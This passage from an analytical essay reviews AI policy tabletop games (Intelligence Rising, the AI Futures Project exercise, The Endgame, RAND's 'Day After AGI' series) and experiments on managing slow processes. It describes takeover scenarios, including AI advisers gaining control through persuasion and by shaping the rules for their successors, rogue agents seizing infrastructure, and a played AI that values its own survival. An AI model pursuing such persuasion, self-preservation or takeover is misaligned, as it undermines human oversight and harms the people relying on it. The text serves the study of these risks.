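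Another rule makes bad endings more likely. Each team that finishes the most advanced AI rolls separately for safety, and a single failure spoils the ending for everyone. Several teams often finish on the last turn. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, to use an invented figure, three systems would have a 34% chance of all being safe. The real world may well work this way, but the rule also means that many games end in sudden disaster, whatever happened in the previous ten years.

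The facilitators' form may add its own bias. Facilitators use it to rate how strongly eleven themes featured in the game. The themes the paper names are agreements between states or companies, military actions or threats, espionage and cyber operations, and competition for researchers, all of which are things a team does on purpose. If a ministry in the game had gradually become unable to work without AI, the facilitator might have had nowhere to record it except the form's narrative section.

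### Slow governments and fading attention

Still, the 43 games contained a good deal besides spies and missiles. Governments reacted slowly, and some of their players were still using their two actions on misinformation and data rules while companies tried to automate jobs on a large scale. Economic delegation was therefore happening in view of the players best placed to respond to it.

However, the slowness is weaker evidence of bureaucratic inertia than it seems, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. Players could have acted early but mostly failed to, even after the same thing had happened several times in one afternoon.

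The stability score comes closer to showing a slow decline. It starts at seven out of ten and has typically dropped to two or three by the fourth turn, mainly because of hostile acts between the two countries and harmful side effects of AI that nobody dealt with (the designers call these "concerns"). At that rate it would reach zero in about the sixth or seventh turn, roughly when the game ends. The decline resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, but the score combines the effects of lost jobs and naval blockades, so players can't tell from it whether a drop reflects people losing influence over their institutions or a naval standoff off Taiwan.

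Public opinion enters the structured game mainly through American elections. The facilitator rolls dice to decide an election every second turn, taking account of conditions such as unrest over unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign interference. The US team often devoted its actions to winning, especially in the turn before a presidential vote. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset agreements made in earlier turns, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that races are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". AI was the main election issue in only a few games, and only near the end. Public opinion could therefore have a large effect every four years, but the turns were too long to show how it formed between elections.

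In some games, a government took strong action on AI safety early, but then its attention moved elsewhere and the policy lost momentum without anyone deciding to abandon it. No rule required this, and it is the best evidence against a simple skew towards sudden events. Players also rarely seemed aware that early policy choices would limit later ones. Both behaviours are common in real institutions, and both appeared within a few hours among people who had often come specifically to think about AI.

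The players' worries also changed during the game. In the first couple of turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they talked mostly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they moved on to catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this shift to the way public debate has developed. The technology tree would also encourage it, since the weaker systems come first and the most dangerous ones last. The falling stability score suggests that players had not solved the earlier problems when they stopped discussing them.

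Players openly objected to one slow route to lost control, in which a single company becomes rich enough to "capture the future" without attacking anyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players may have been judging markets realistically, or may have found an extreme but possible outcome hard to imagine, and they point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. Both explanations seem reasonable. Players had grounds for doubt, because a government team can nationalise a company that grows too strong, and Chinese teams often did. But Jones found that familiar developments are easier to accept, and people who follow AI politics have considered an invasion of Taiwan many times.

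### Advisers nobody can do without

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, runs an exercise that covers a much shorter period. It follows the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing it with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months.

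Adler played the AI system. A dice roll at the start decided its values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. This way, the organisers don't decide in advance whether the AI is dangerous. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Because the AI is played by a person who can form a plan, a deliberate takeover is easy to play and an aimless drift is harder.

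Even so, the exercise has produced a form of delegation that Intelligence Rising's rules barely cover. One player has described two variants. In the first, the US government was competent and very worried about an AI takeover. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, so it had little leverage to push for a pause. It also had little time, because the game began only about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

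The player concluded that AI systems can in effect take over through persuasion early in the game. Once AI advisers are good enough, everyone of strategic importance needs one because their rivals have one. The AI systems then use disagreements between people to advance their own aims. They can also influence the people who write the rules for how AI systems should behave, so that the next version suits the AI systems better.

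This is similar to the example of ten firms whose honest advisers tell them all to replace their managers, except that the advisers in the game have plans of their own. Competition makes people depend on the advisers, who can then take over without an attack. A tabletop exercise can show this kind of takeover well because it happens mostly through persuasion, and players spend most of their time talking. But it happens within months, and only a handful of leaders come to rely on the advisers. A whole civil service would take much longer to forget how to write its own policy, and the exercise has no players to represent it.

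The same player doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the games, and the result depends on that persuasiveness. Everyone at the table knows that the AI is supposed to be brilliant and may feel obliged to let it succeed, whereas a real minister could find the adviser annoying rather than persuasive.

When a player controls the AI, that player can also stop a process that would be hard to stop in reality. In another run of the exercise, all the AI systems had values that conflicted with people's, and they refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In a world with thousands of competing AI systems and owners, however, one group's caution might only have left others to build it.

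### The public gets three chairs

The Endgame, a shorter game by D. Scott Phoenix, included a team called "The Public". Other teams represented AI companies, investors, the Chinese government and the AI itself. About 40 people played a test version in Berkeley, California, in three rounds that took roughly an hour and a half. The three players on the public's team did little for two rounds except grumble and worry. Then they attempted a coup against the US government, and the game ended without settling whether they had succeeded.

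Two rounds of complaining is a fairly realistic picture of public opinion, because complaints usually build up for a long time before they affect anything. The Endgame had no resources or scores to record that buildup, so the team could make a difference only by announcing something big enough to need a ruling, and the last round was its last chance. A game designer who attended blamed the game's design and has since suggested other ways to include the public. An earlier version also had a European Union team, which Phoenix dropped because its players had so little to do.

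The designers of Intelligence Rising had also tried extra teams during the game's free-form years. Teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few useful actions and seldom affected the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that such groups may matter little in reality as well, because so few companies and states control AI development.

An organiser of the AI Futures Project exercise made a similar argument about the second variant. For part of that game, the general public had access to the best AI systems, but this didn't change the result much. If AI systems that worked towards the same goals are counted as one group, the five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

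If power over AI really is this concentrated, a game with only a few players is a fair model of who will win the race. It is a worse model of slow loss of control, because a game in which the public starts with no influence cannot show the public losing it.

In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw for a game in which organised campaigners had several seats. They played four rounds in three hours, using an adaptation of the AI Futures Project exercise. The other players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders and the media. The scenario opened in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

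The campaigners organised large protests against the system in several African regions, but these had very little effect on consumers, who wanted cheap and plentiful chicken. In the first round the US government banned cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) by executive order, and the domestic industry never recovered. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American companies developed AGI after the second round. The government then ordered the company to fire the strikers because the company could now replace them. As the risk of war grew, governments cared more about food supplies and less about how anyone treated the chickens. One player, in the role of a donor, tried to assassinate the US president. The game ended with the United States and China close to a world war.

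Some gradual changes survived all this. Alternative proteins spread in most countries outside the United States, partly because AI sped up their development and partly because governments began to treat them as a matter of national security. Campaigners and meat companies started to agree on welfare measures that the new farms could monitor, but the work lost momentum when no law or retailer required it. This is a plausible way for a reform to fail, though it took up much less of the story than the approach of war.

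Sentient Futures reports that conventional tactics such as public pressure "lacked time to mature". One participant came away believing that the chance to influence the future for animals is closing fast. The participant may be right, but the game is poor evidence for it because a campaign has little time to mature in four rounds, especially when AGI arrives halfway through. Whether real campaigns have time depends on how fast AI develops, which the players could not learn from the game.

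The organisers also said that if they ran the game again, they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race. The players were leaders of the animal movement at an event about animals, but they still used too many of their actions on the race.

### The games side by side

The four games differ most in how much simulated time they cover and in what the rules allow to build up between turns.

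| Game | Simulated time | Seats | How slow processes appear | Typical or reported ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Eight to twelve years, in two-year turns | Two governments and two technology companies | Economic delegation as companies automate jobs; inertia as late policy; public opinion through elections and the stability score; culture mostly as disinformation | Dice decide whether the most advanced AI is safe, often during a conflict |
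| AI Futures Project exercise | A few months per round | About a dozen people, including the US president and the AI system | Leaders delegate their judgement to AI advisers | An easy human win in one variant and an AI takeover in another |
| The Endgame | Three rounds | About 40 people, three of them as the public | Public opinion as complaints, then a coup | The test game left the coup unresolved |
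| Animal-welfare game | Four rounds, starting in January 2029 | 19 people, including campaigners, funders and media | Public opinion through campaigns; economic change as new proteins spread and AI replaces workers | The United States and China close to war |

Intelligence Rising covers the longest period. It has a track but no player representing the public, while The Endgame had such a player but no track. Cultural drift hardly appears in any of the games. The exceptions are disinformation and, in the Warsaw game, the Chinese public's preference for pork, which hindered a plan to replace it with chicken.

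### Rules, players or the world

A report by a player or facilitator can show that something is possible in a tabletop exercise. For example, one game in which a safety policy gradually lost support disproves the claim that such games can show only sudden events. It is much harder to tell from these reports whether sudden events dominate because of the rules, because of who plays, or because a real AI race would be full of them.

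The closest available comparison is between Intelligence Rising's free-form and structured games. Avin and colleagues report that topics in the free-form games included unemployment, inequality and unrest, the redistribution of wealth, religion and new social movements. The later paper sorts the recurring themes of the structured games into twelve groups. Most concern espionage, racing, rival blocs, weapons or supplies, and only slow policy and disruptive elections are close to bureaucratic inertia or public opinion. The same people ran both versions over similar periods of simulated time, so the rules seem a plausible cause of the difference.

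The two lists have different criteria, though. A topic could make the first list by coming up once in more than 30 games, while the second includes only what three facilitators remembered as a pattern. If a new religion had appeared in two of the 43 structured games, the facilitators probably wouldn't have mentioned it. Players in the free-form games could also choose roles that interested them, so a different mix of people and roles may explain part of the change.

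The players themselves are a plausible cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games focused more on races and the difficulty of coordination as participants' knowledge of AI risk grew over the years. People who have read about an AI race know how one is supposed to go, and so do the facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

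Sentient Futures reports that every run of its animal-welfare game ended in escalation between the United States and China. These repeated endings are also less informative than they seem, because the group first ran the AI Futures Project exercise unchanged and then modified it, so all the runs share the same basic design. Three games with unrelated rules and players that ended the same way would be much stronger evidence.

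The games may also be right. The United States and China do compete over AI, companies do try to steal each other's secrets, and a game in which nobody spied would be less realistic. Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Even experts predicted badly when they relied on imagination alone. This is a good reason to take the games seriously as a guide to how a trailing government might behave in a crisis. But because the experiments tested predictions of conflict rather than drift, they offer little evidence about whether that crisis would come before or after people had handed over most of their decisions to AI.

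Someone would have to give similar groups the same scenario under different rules to separate these explanations. One group might play in two-year turns and another in three-month turns, or half the groups might have a score for how many decisions people still make. Facilitators could start more simply by asking players after each game which important decisions in the final turn a human could still have reversed, and writing the answer on the form.

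## Crisis-room exercises: RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND, the institute behind the Cold War crisis games, now also runs exercises about AI. They are much shorter than the race games and usually begin with an emergency. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players per session. The series has grown since. An undated RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total in the hundreds, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 sessions of two economic and civil-society scenarios alone.

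### A meeting of the president's advisers

In the "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, their imaginary staffs offer courses of action, and the players agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or goes in an unexpected direction, and the players repeat the process.

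The organisers write both turns in advance, so nobody has to rule on what the players' actions cause. This makes sessions easy to run and compare, but players never see the effects of their choices. The players are also all on the same side, and China, the AI companies and the AI systems appear only in the briefings. By Schelling's standard, which requires two separate decision centres, the exercise is closer to a committee meeting than a game. It can show what officials would want to know and where they would disagree, but not how an opponent would respond.

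The story takes place 12 to 18 months after the session. Players must assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies a change. This is close to Jones's old advice, and it lets a busy official take part without preparation. But it also leaves out the slow changes that would happen in the meantime. If people handed over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI every quarter, the invented rate used earlier, the human share would fall to 81% in 12 months and 74% in 18, but under RAND's rule players would assume it hadn't changed.

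### Why RAND rehearses crises

RAND has good reasons for using crises. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, let alone on how its effects will appear. Smith and colleagues therefore think US policy is more likely to develop through crises and specific incidents that demand a response than to be made mainly in advance. Whether AI policy has actually followed crises is a separate question, but if it does, officials will make important choices in a hurry and would make them better with a plan.

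Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A hospital can rehearse for a train crash without forecasting one, and a plan for rogue AI agents could be worth having even if such agents are unlikely. RAND can also repeat a two-hour exercise with many different groups, which helps when nobody knows whose experience will turn out to be relevant. Smith and colleagues are waiting to judge which policies are best until they have run each scenario enough times to look for trends.

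Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, objects to the whole tradition in *The Day After 2* (2026), a response to reports that AI companies are holding their own "day after" exercises. Lawson says the standard script treats catastrophe as inevitable and assumes that Washington will act only afterward, unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Lawson traces this script to a 1983 television film about nuclear war and to RAND's cyber exercises of the 1990s. In one of those exercises, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks, but Lawson writes that in the actual 2026 war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

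This is a fair warning to anyone who treats such scenarios as forecasts. RAND says it doesn't, and Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important. For slow loss of control, a bigger problem is the premise that governments make AI policy only when an incident forces them to. If that is true, a decline that never produces an incident will get no policy. Exercises built on that premise prepare officials for incidents that would have forced them to act anyway.

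On the other hand, a sudden crisis can lead players to talk about a slow trend. RAND's original "Day After" project did this with nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) starts from the "steady diffusion" of nuclear technology, which was making bombs easier to build in more countries every year. Its four series of exercises gave more than 200 participants scenarios in which somebody used nuclear weapons. In one scenario, a regional opponent attacked South Korea, and in another, two newly armed states fought in South Asia.

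The participants still discussed the long term. They considered giving security guarantees to governments that might want a bomb, pressing for the "virtual abolition" of nuclear weapons worldwide, or accepting that the weapons would spread and trying to build stable deterrence among many countries. These options all address proliferation rather than a particular explosion. But the participants already knew proliferation well. It had a treaty and a short list of worrying countries, and a nuclear explosion is obviously connected to it. Delegation to AI has no such treaty or list, and an attack by rogue AI agents could lead players to discuss hackers rather than delegation.

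### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

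A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and have started taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because the risk is often described as very large, although they grant that it is unclear what form it would take. Their scenario presents it as a sudden event with a known date and a death toll.

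The four groups had 50 players in total, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted of 11 officials, three of whom were current or former principals, the most senior rank, while the third had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one member of government staff. The published results mostly give the number of groups that raised a point, not which ones, so it is hard to tell whether experience in government made any difference. But several requests came up in all four groups, so they probably did not reflect one group's particular preoccupations.

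Players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and move forces to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further. Players wanted a much faster way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

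All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but found they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown, or how to work with the companies involved, some of them abroad. Some players suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an AI agent might have taken over the software.

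By the second turn, players assumed that the agents had compromised much of the country's critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery. They asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and one group noted that its own phones and email might no longer be safe. Players brainstormed ways to attack the agents, from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

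Only two groups discussed the public. In the first turn, their players mainly wanted to avoid panic. In the second turn, some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. They agreed that the government should have a message ready, but not on its content.

### Where the requests came from

Most of these requests were already in the scenario. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the US government struggles to attribute the attack, weighs military options and considers whether to shut down digital systems. The players must first decide how to respond when they don't know whom to blame. Given this setup, they could be expected to ask for better attribution and better ways to shut systems down.

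The note-taking narrows the results further. Notetakers listen for key issues, capabilities that players want, and "playbooks", meaning plans that someone should write in advance. They also record needs that the discussion only implies. If a player had complained that the country should never have automated its water supply so thoroughly, the notetakers might well have recorded a request for manual backups.

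Such requests have changed little since an older series of exercises. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on six runs of a "Day After" exercise about a conflict with Iran, in which attackers could strike American computer networks. The players, in 1995, were troubled that they couldn't reliably tell an attack from an accident or identify the attacker. They wanted someone in the president's office to take charge. They also liked an idea that the organisers had put into the exercise, a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country running.

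Thirty years later, players facing rogue AI agents asked for much the same things. They may have been responding to problems common to large cyberattacks, in which case their requests reveal little about AI in particular. The requests may also have recurred because nobody met them the first time.

The two series differ over shutdowns. In 1995 the players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would be useless as a defence, and some doubted it was even possible. The 2025 players shared the doubts about feasibility but wanted the capability anyway. The difference in threat seems a likely reason, because a government can bargain with Iran or threaten it, but can't do either with agents that spread by themselves and answer to nobody. So the format doesn't determine everything players say. They also respond to the danger in the scenario, which here was an attack.

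### Dependence that lasts longer than a week

The players came close to discussing dependence on AI when they considered the consequences of switching machines off. They expected emergency measures to do serious social and economic damage, but couldn't estimate how much and asked for more analysis. A week-long scenario can thus show that a country depends on automated systems, but not how that dependence grew, because it barely changes during the game.

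A water company might spend ten years dismissing the people who know how to work its valves by hand. Players in the exercise can't object, because the dismissals happen before the first turn or after the last. They also can't find out whether voters would keep paying for staff who duplicate a machine's work through a decade when nothing goes wrong. They may ask for manual backups, but the game ends before anyone has to maintain them.

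Some of the requests would make the dependence worse. In every group, at least some players argued that countering AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and wanted plans for developing these quickly. Many also noted that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, so the government might need their help to analyse a rogue system. Both ideas are sensible in an emergency, but if they became permanent, the government would rely on AI systems for its defence and on the companies that build them for advice about whether they were safe. Kulveit and colleagues worry about arrangements of this kind.

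The two most prominent requests, better attribution and a shutdown switch, would also do little about a slow loss of control. Attribution helps when there is a culprit, and there is none when thousands of firms each replace a few managers. A shutdown switch helps only if people can bear the consequences of using it. Backup systems are more widely useful, because a country that could still run its hospitals and banks by other means could turn off an AI system either on the day of an attack or after twenty years of delegation.

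### Races, viruses and a national champion

Two Moonshots, another scenario in the series, involves no attack. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a US company says it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Players argued over whether to believe the technical claims and whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

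Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed letting AI companies use sensitive or even classified government data. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted the government to act faster than its usual procedures allow. Such choices could shape the relationship between the state and the companies for decades, so Two Moonshots includes some decisions that might lead to a slow loss of control. But players make these decisions to compete in the race, and no later turn shows their consequences.

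In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, a pandemic follows, and governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that 119 people took part in ten exercises and that their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This request closely followed the threat, as it had in Robot Insurgency, where players asked to identify an attacker. Girven also lists Cyber Surprise among the scenarios and says the crises range from economic disruption and cyber-shock to rogue agents and geopolitical flashpoints.

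A European version came closer to representing slow change, perhaps by accident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone could download it.

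The officials debated whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had decided in advance how many would amount to a national emergency. The officials asked for agreed thresholds, which would be just as useful for recognizing a slow loss of control. A government could decide now that it will hold a review once AI systems settle half of all benefit claims without a human reading them.

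These ministers also depended on the company they were supposed to control. They had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment of its risks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging something the state had paid for. The scenario began with this dependence already in place, as crisis games usually do, but it made the players treat it as a political problem. A two-turn exercise can therefore show what it is like to govern after years of delegation, if the designer describes those years in the opening briefing.

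### Working backwards from the attack

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to look back at their first decisions. Some sessions also use backcasting, in which players start from the crisis and consider what someone could have done earlier to prevent it, or to limit the damage if it was bound to happen. Backcasting gives players their best chance of identifying slower causes, because they are no longer confined to the week of the attack.

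Robot Insurgency mentions backcasting in connection with two of the sessions, where players discussed building shutdown switches into many kinds of networked products. They worried about security, civil rights, and whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. These are real questions of long-term policy that players might never have reached while the agents were spreading. But the players were still proposing the same remedy they had wanted during the crisis, only installed a few years earlier.

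A facilitator could lead the players to earlier causes by asking "why?" after each answer. Suppose the players say that the agents seized a city's water pumps, so the pumps should have had a switch. If the staff could not have run the pumps by hand after using it, the city also needed trained staff. Perhaps the water company had stopped the training to save money, because its regulator cared only about low bills. By then the players would be discussing economic delegation and bureaucratic inertia, and a remedy might be to change what the regulator rewards. However, a two-hour session that already includes two briefings and two debates leaves little time for this.

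Even a long backcasting session would be limited by its starting point. Players who begin with 26 deaths in Los Angeles will look for the causes of those deaths, but many of the changes in a slow loss of control don't cause deaths like these. Players could begin with a parliament in 2040 that approves budgets none of its members can understand, and ask what people should have done in each of the years before. RAND has used backcasting on broader subjects than a single attack. In June 2024 it held a workshop in Washington with the Long Run Institute that combined backcasting with a second method. The published proceedings (RAND, 2025) list the disempowerment of many humans among the dangers of AI.

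## Experiments on people steering slow systems

Players might ignore a slow decline even if the designer starts the game in 2040 or builds the decline into the rules from the first turn. When nobody in a game responds to a slow loss of control, the designer may have left the trend out, or the players may have overlooked it. Real ministers may overlook slow trends too, in which case the game is realistic. Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s by putting people in charge of simulated systems. A computer usually runs the simulation, so the trend continues whether or not anyone mentions it.

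### Ten years as mayor of Lohhausen

The best known of these systems is Lohhausen, an imaginary small town in central Europe. In the lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), Dörner (1983) traces the idea to the belief, common among people who write letters to newspapers, that they could govern better than politicians if given the chance. He and his colleagues used Lohhausen to let some people try governing.

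Each participant ran the town as mayor for 120 simulated months. They learned that many young people were out of work, that the swimming pool needed new tiles and that transport links were poor, along with many other problems of varying importance. Without a list of options, they asked questions, thought aloud and made decisions, and the computer worked out the effects. Each of the eight sessions covered about 15 months, roughly as long as a turn in the early AI role-plays. According to the blog post *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), there were 48 participants, and many of them ruined the town.

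Dörner compared the most and least successful mayors. The least successful took up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it when a more conspicuous one appeared, so their actions in one session had little to do with those in the session before. The most successful worked out what they wanted and kept to it. They also made more decisions and backed up each main measure with several smaller ones.

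Dörner explains the jumping about partly through deadlines. He assumes that people have many intentions at once and act on whichever has the strongest pull at the time. The pull depends on the intention's importance and rises steeply as the last chance to act approaches. If he is right, people will often neglect a problem with no visible deadline, such as a slow loss of control, to deal with a less important one due by Friday. Dörner programmed a computer to choose this way and thought the result looked human, but he did not yet know whether the model could predict what a real person would do.

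The comparison between good and poor mayors is weakened by the fact that a collapsing town produces more emergencies. Some mayors may have chased emergencies because they were already failing, rather than the reverse. Dörner also reports that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well. That could mean that governing a town takes some other skill, or that a single run is a poor measure of any skill. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, acknowledge that researchers have always argued about how to assess performance in such scenarios. In a separate review, Funke points out that the Lohhausen study also tested training, which people often forget because the training results were much less striking than the finding about intelligence.

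Still, all 48 mayors governed the same town with the same trends, and some of them did it well. People can therefore steer a slow system, at least when one person has complete authority over it, but a designer can't assume that they will.

### Beer that arrives late

The beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how people can cause a problem without realising it, whereas a mayor in Lohhausen could fail by neglecting one. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they order beer from the next business up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from the fifth week until the end.

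That is the only outside event in the game. The shop runs short and orders extra. The extra beer takes weeks to arrive, so the shop orders even more, and the wholesaler sees a surge in demand and does the same. By the time the brewery has caught up, everyone has far more beer than they can sell and stops ordering. Teams' costs average about ten times what they could have been.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of MIT fitted a simple rule to the players' orders. Players started from a guess about demand and adjusted it to fill the gap in their stock, but took too little account of the beer they had already ordered. They were insensitive to the effects of their own decisions. When asked afterwards what customers had done, most players draw a demand curve that swings up and down, though the players themselves caused the swings.

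A ministry could make the same mistake if it cut training, found five years later that nobody could check the AI system's work, and blamed a sudden shortage of skilled people. The analogy is only partial, because players in the beer game overreact to a shortage they can see, whereas the worry about slow loss of control is that nobody reacts at all. But the game shows that people can live through a delayed process and misremember it as a series of outside events. The error also seems to have a counterpart in business. Sterman (2015) opens *Booms, Busts, and Beer* by observing that factory output often fluctuates more than consumer purchases.

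### How many people are in the shop?

Both of these simulations have delays and many interacting parts. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested whether people would still make mistakes without these complications. They used one stock (a quantity that builds up or drains away) and two flows, one adding to the stock and one taking from it. In the version below, people enter and leave a department store over twelve minutes.

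| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

In which minute were the most people in the store, and in which were the fewest?

The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, as they do for the first six minutes. In minute seven the numbers are equal, and from minute eight more people leave than enter. So the store is fullest around minute seven, with 12 more people than at the start. After that, 24 more people leave than enter, so the store is emptiest at minute twelve, with 12 fewer people than at the start.

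Two tempting answers are minute two, when the crowd grows fastest, and minute nine, when it shrinks fastest. At the end of minute nine, the store still has one more person than when the count began.

Of the 78 MIT graduate students who got this table, 54% answered the first question correctly and 45% the second. An earlier group of 173 students saw a graph covering thirty minutes and did worse (44% and 31%), although about 95% could read off when the most people entered or left. In a final experiment, 282 students drew the number of people in the store from graphs of the flows. Nearly half got the shape wrong, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of a flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock moves in the same way as whatever feeds it.

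The heuristic would mislead anyone watching a slow loss of control. Suppose a ministry has 200 people who can process applications without AI. Over three years, 40, then 30, then 20 of them leave, and the ministry trains ten new ones each year. Departures have halved, so a minister could believe the problem is going away. But the number of trained people has fallen from 200 to 140, and it will keep falling until departures drop to ten a year. Cronin and colleagues describe the same confusion about climate change, where most adults think greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will level off as soon as emissions do.

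### Whether the puzzle is to blame

Cronin and colleagues tested whether the errors come from the way the tasks present the information. People did somewhat better on the first question with bar charts than with line graphs (69% against 52%), though a difference of that size could be chance. Tables and plain text helped no more than graphs. Replacing the story about a store with one about a bathtub or two cars made no clear difference either, but with only 47 students split among the three stories, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

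Some of the wrong answers also look more like caution than confusion. Among students who got the table wrong, 58% said there wasn't enough information to tell. They may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start. That number isn't necessary, but thinking it is seems a more reasonable mistake than picking minute nine.

Practice helped slowly. In one experiment, 32 students could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. Only 16% got the first store question right on the first attempt. The experimenter marked wrong answers without explaining them, and the students tried again. Just over half had answered correctly by the third attempt, and 81% by the ninth. Some may have found the answer by elimination, since a graph has only a few plausible points to choose from.

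Another 37 students first did a warm-up in which ten people entered the store and five left every minute, and the students wrote down how many were inside at each minute. Nearly half got this wrong, mostly by writing five for every minute. Those who got it right did much better on the next task, but about half of them still couldn't say when the store was fullest. The conference paper *Learning How Accumulation Works* likewise describes the error as persisting across subjects and ways of presenting the problem.

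For a game designer, the more useful criticism is that the puzzle makes people infer how many shoppers are in a store, when a real store would count them. A track in a tabletop exercise shows players the stock itself. If the ministry's track reads 200, 170, 150 and 140, players can see that the number is falling, but if a facilitator announces only each year's departures, they have to solve a puzzle that many MIT students fail. Players with a track still have to judge where the number will go next, though a computer model can project it for them, as in some climate games.

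### Do people notice their own reliance on AI?

The ministry's staff are a stock that somebody could count, but a person's habit of asking an AI system what to do is harder to observe. Researchers have only recently begun to measure that habit over long periods.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Fifty-two Americans ran their chat histories, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, through an analysis tool. A language model sorted the personal questions by whether the user wanted the AI to supply a judgement or to help them reach their own. Asking "What should my fitness goals be?" is a request for a judgement, unlike asking for ways to choose fitness goals. The share of personal questions that requested a judgement rose steadily over the period.

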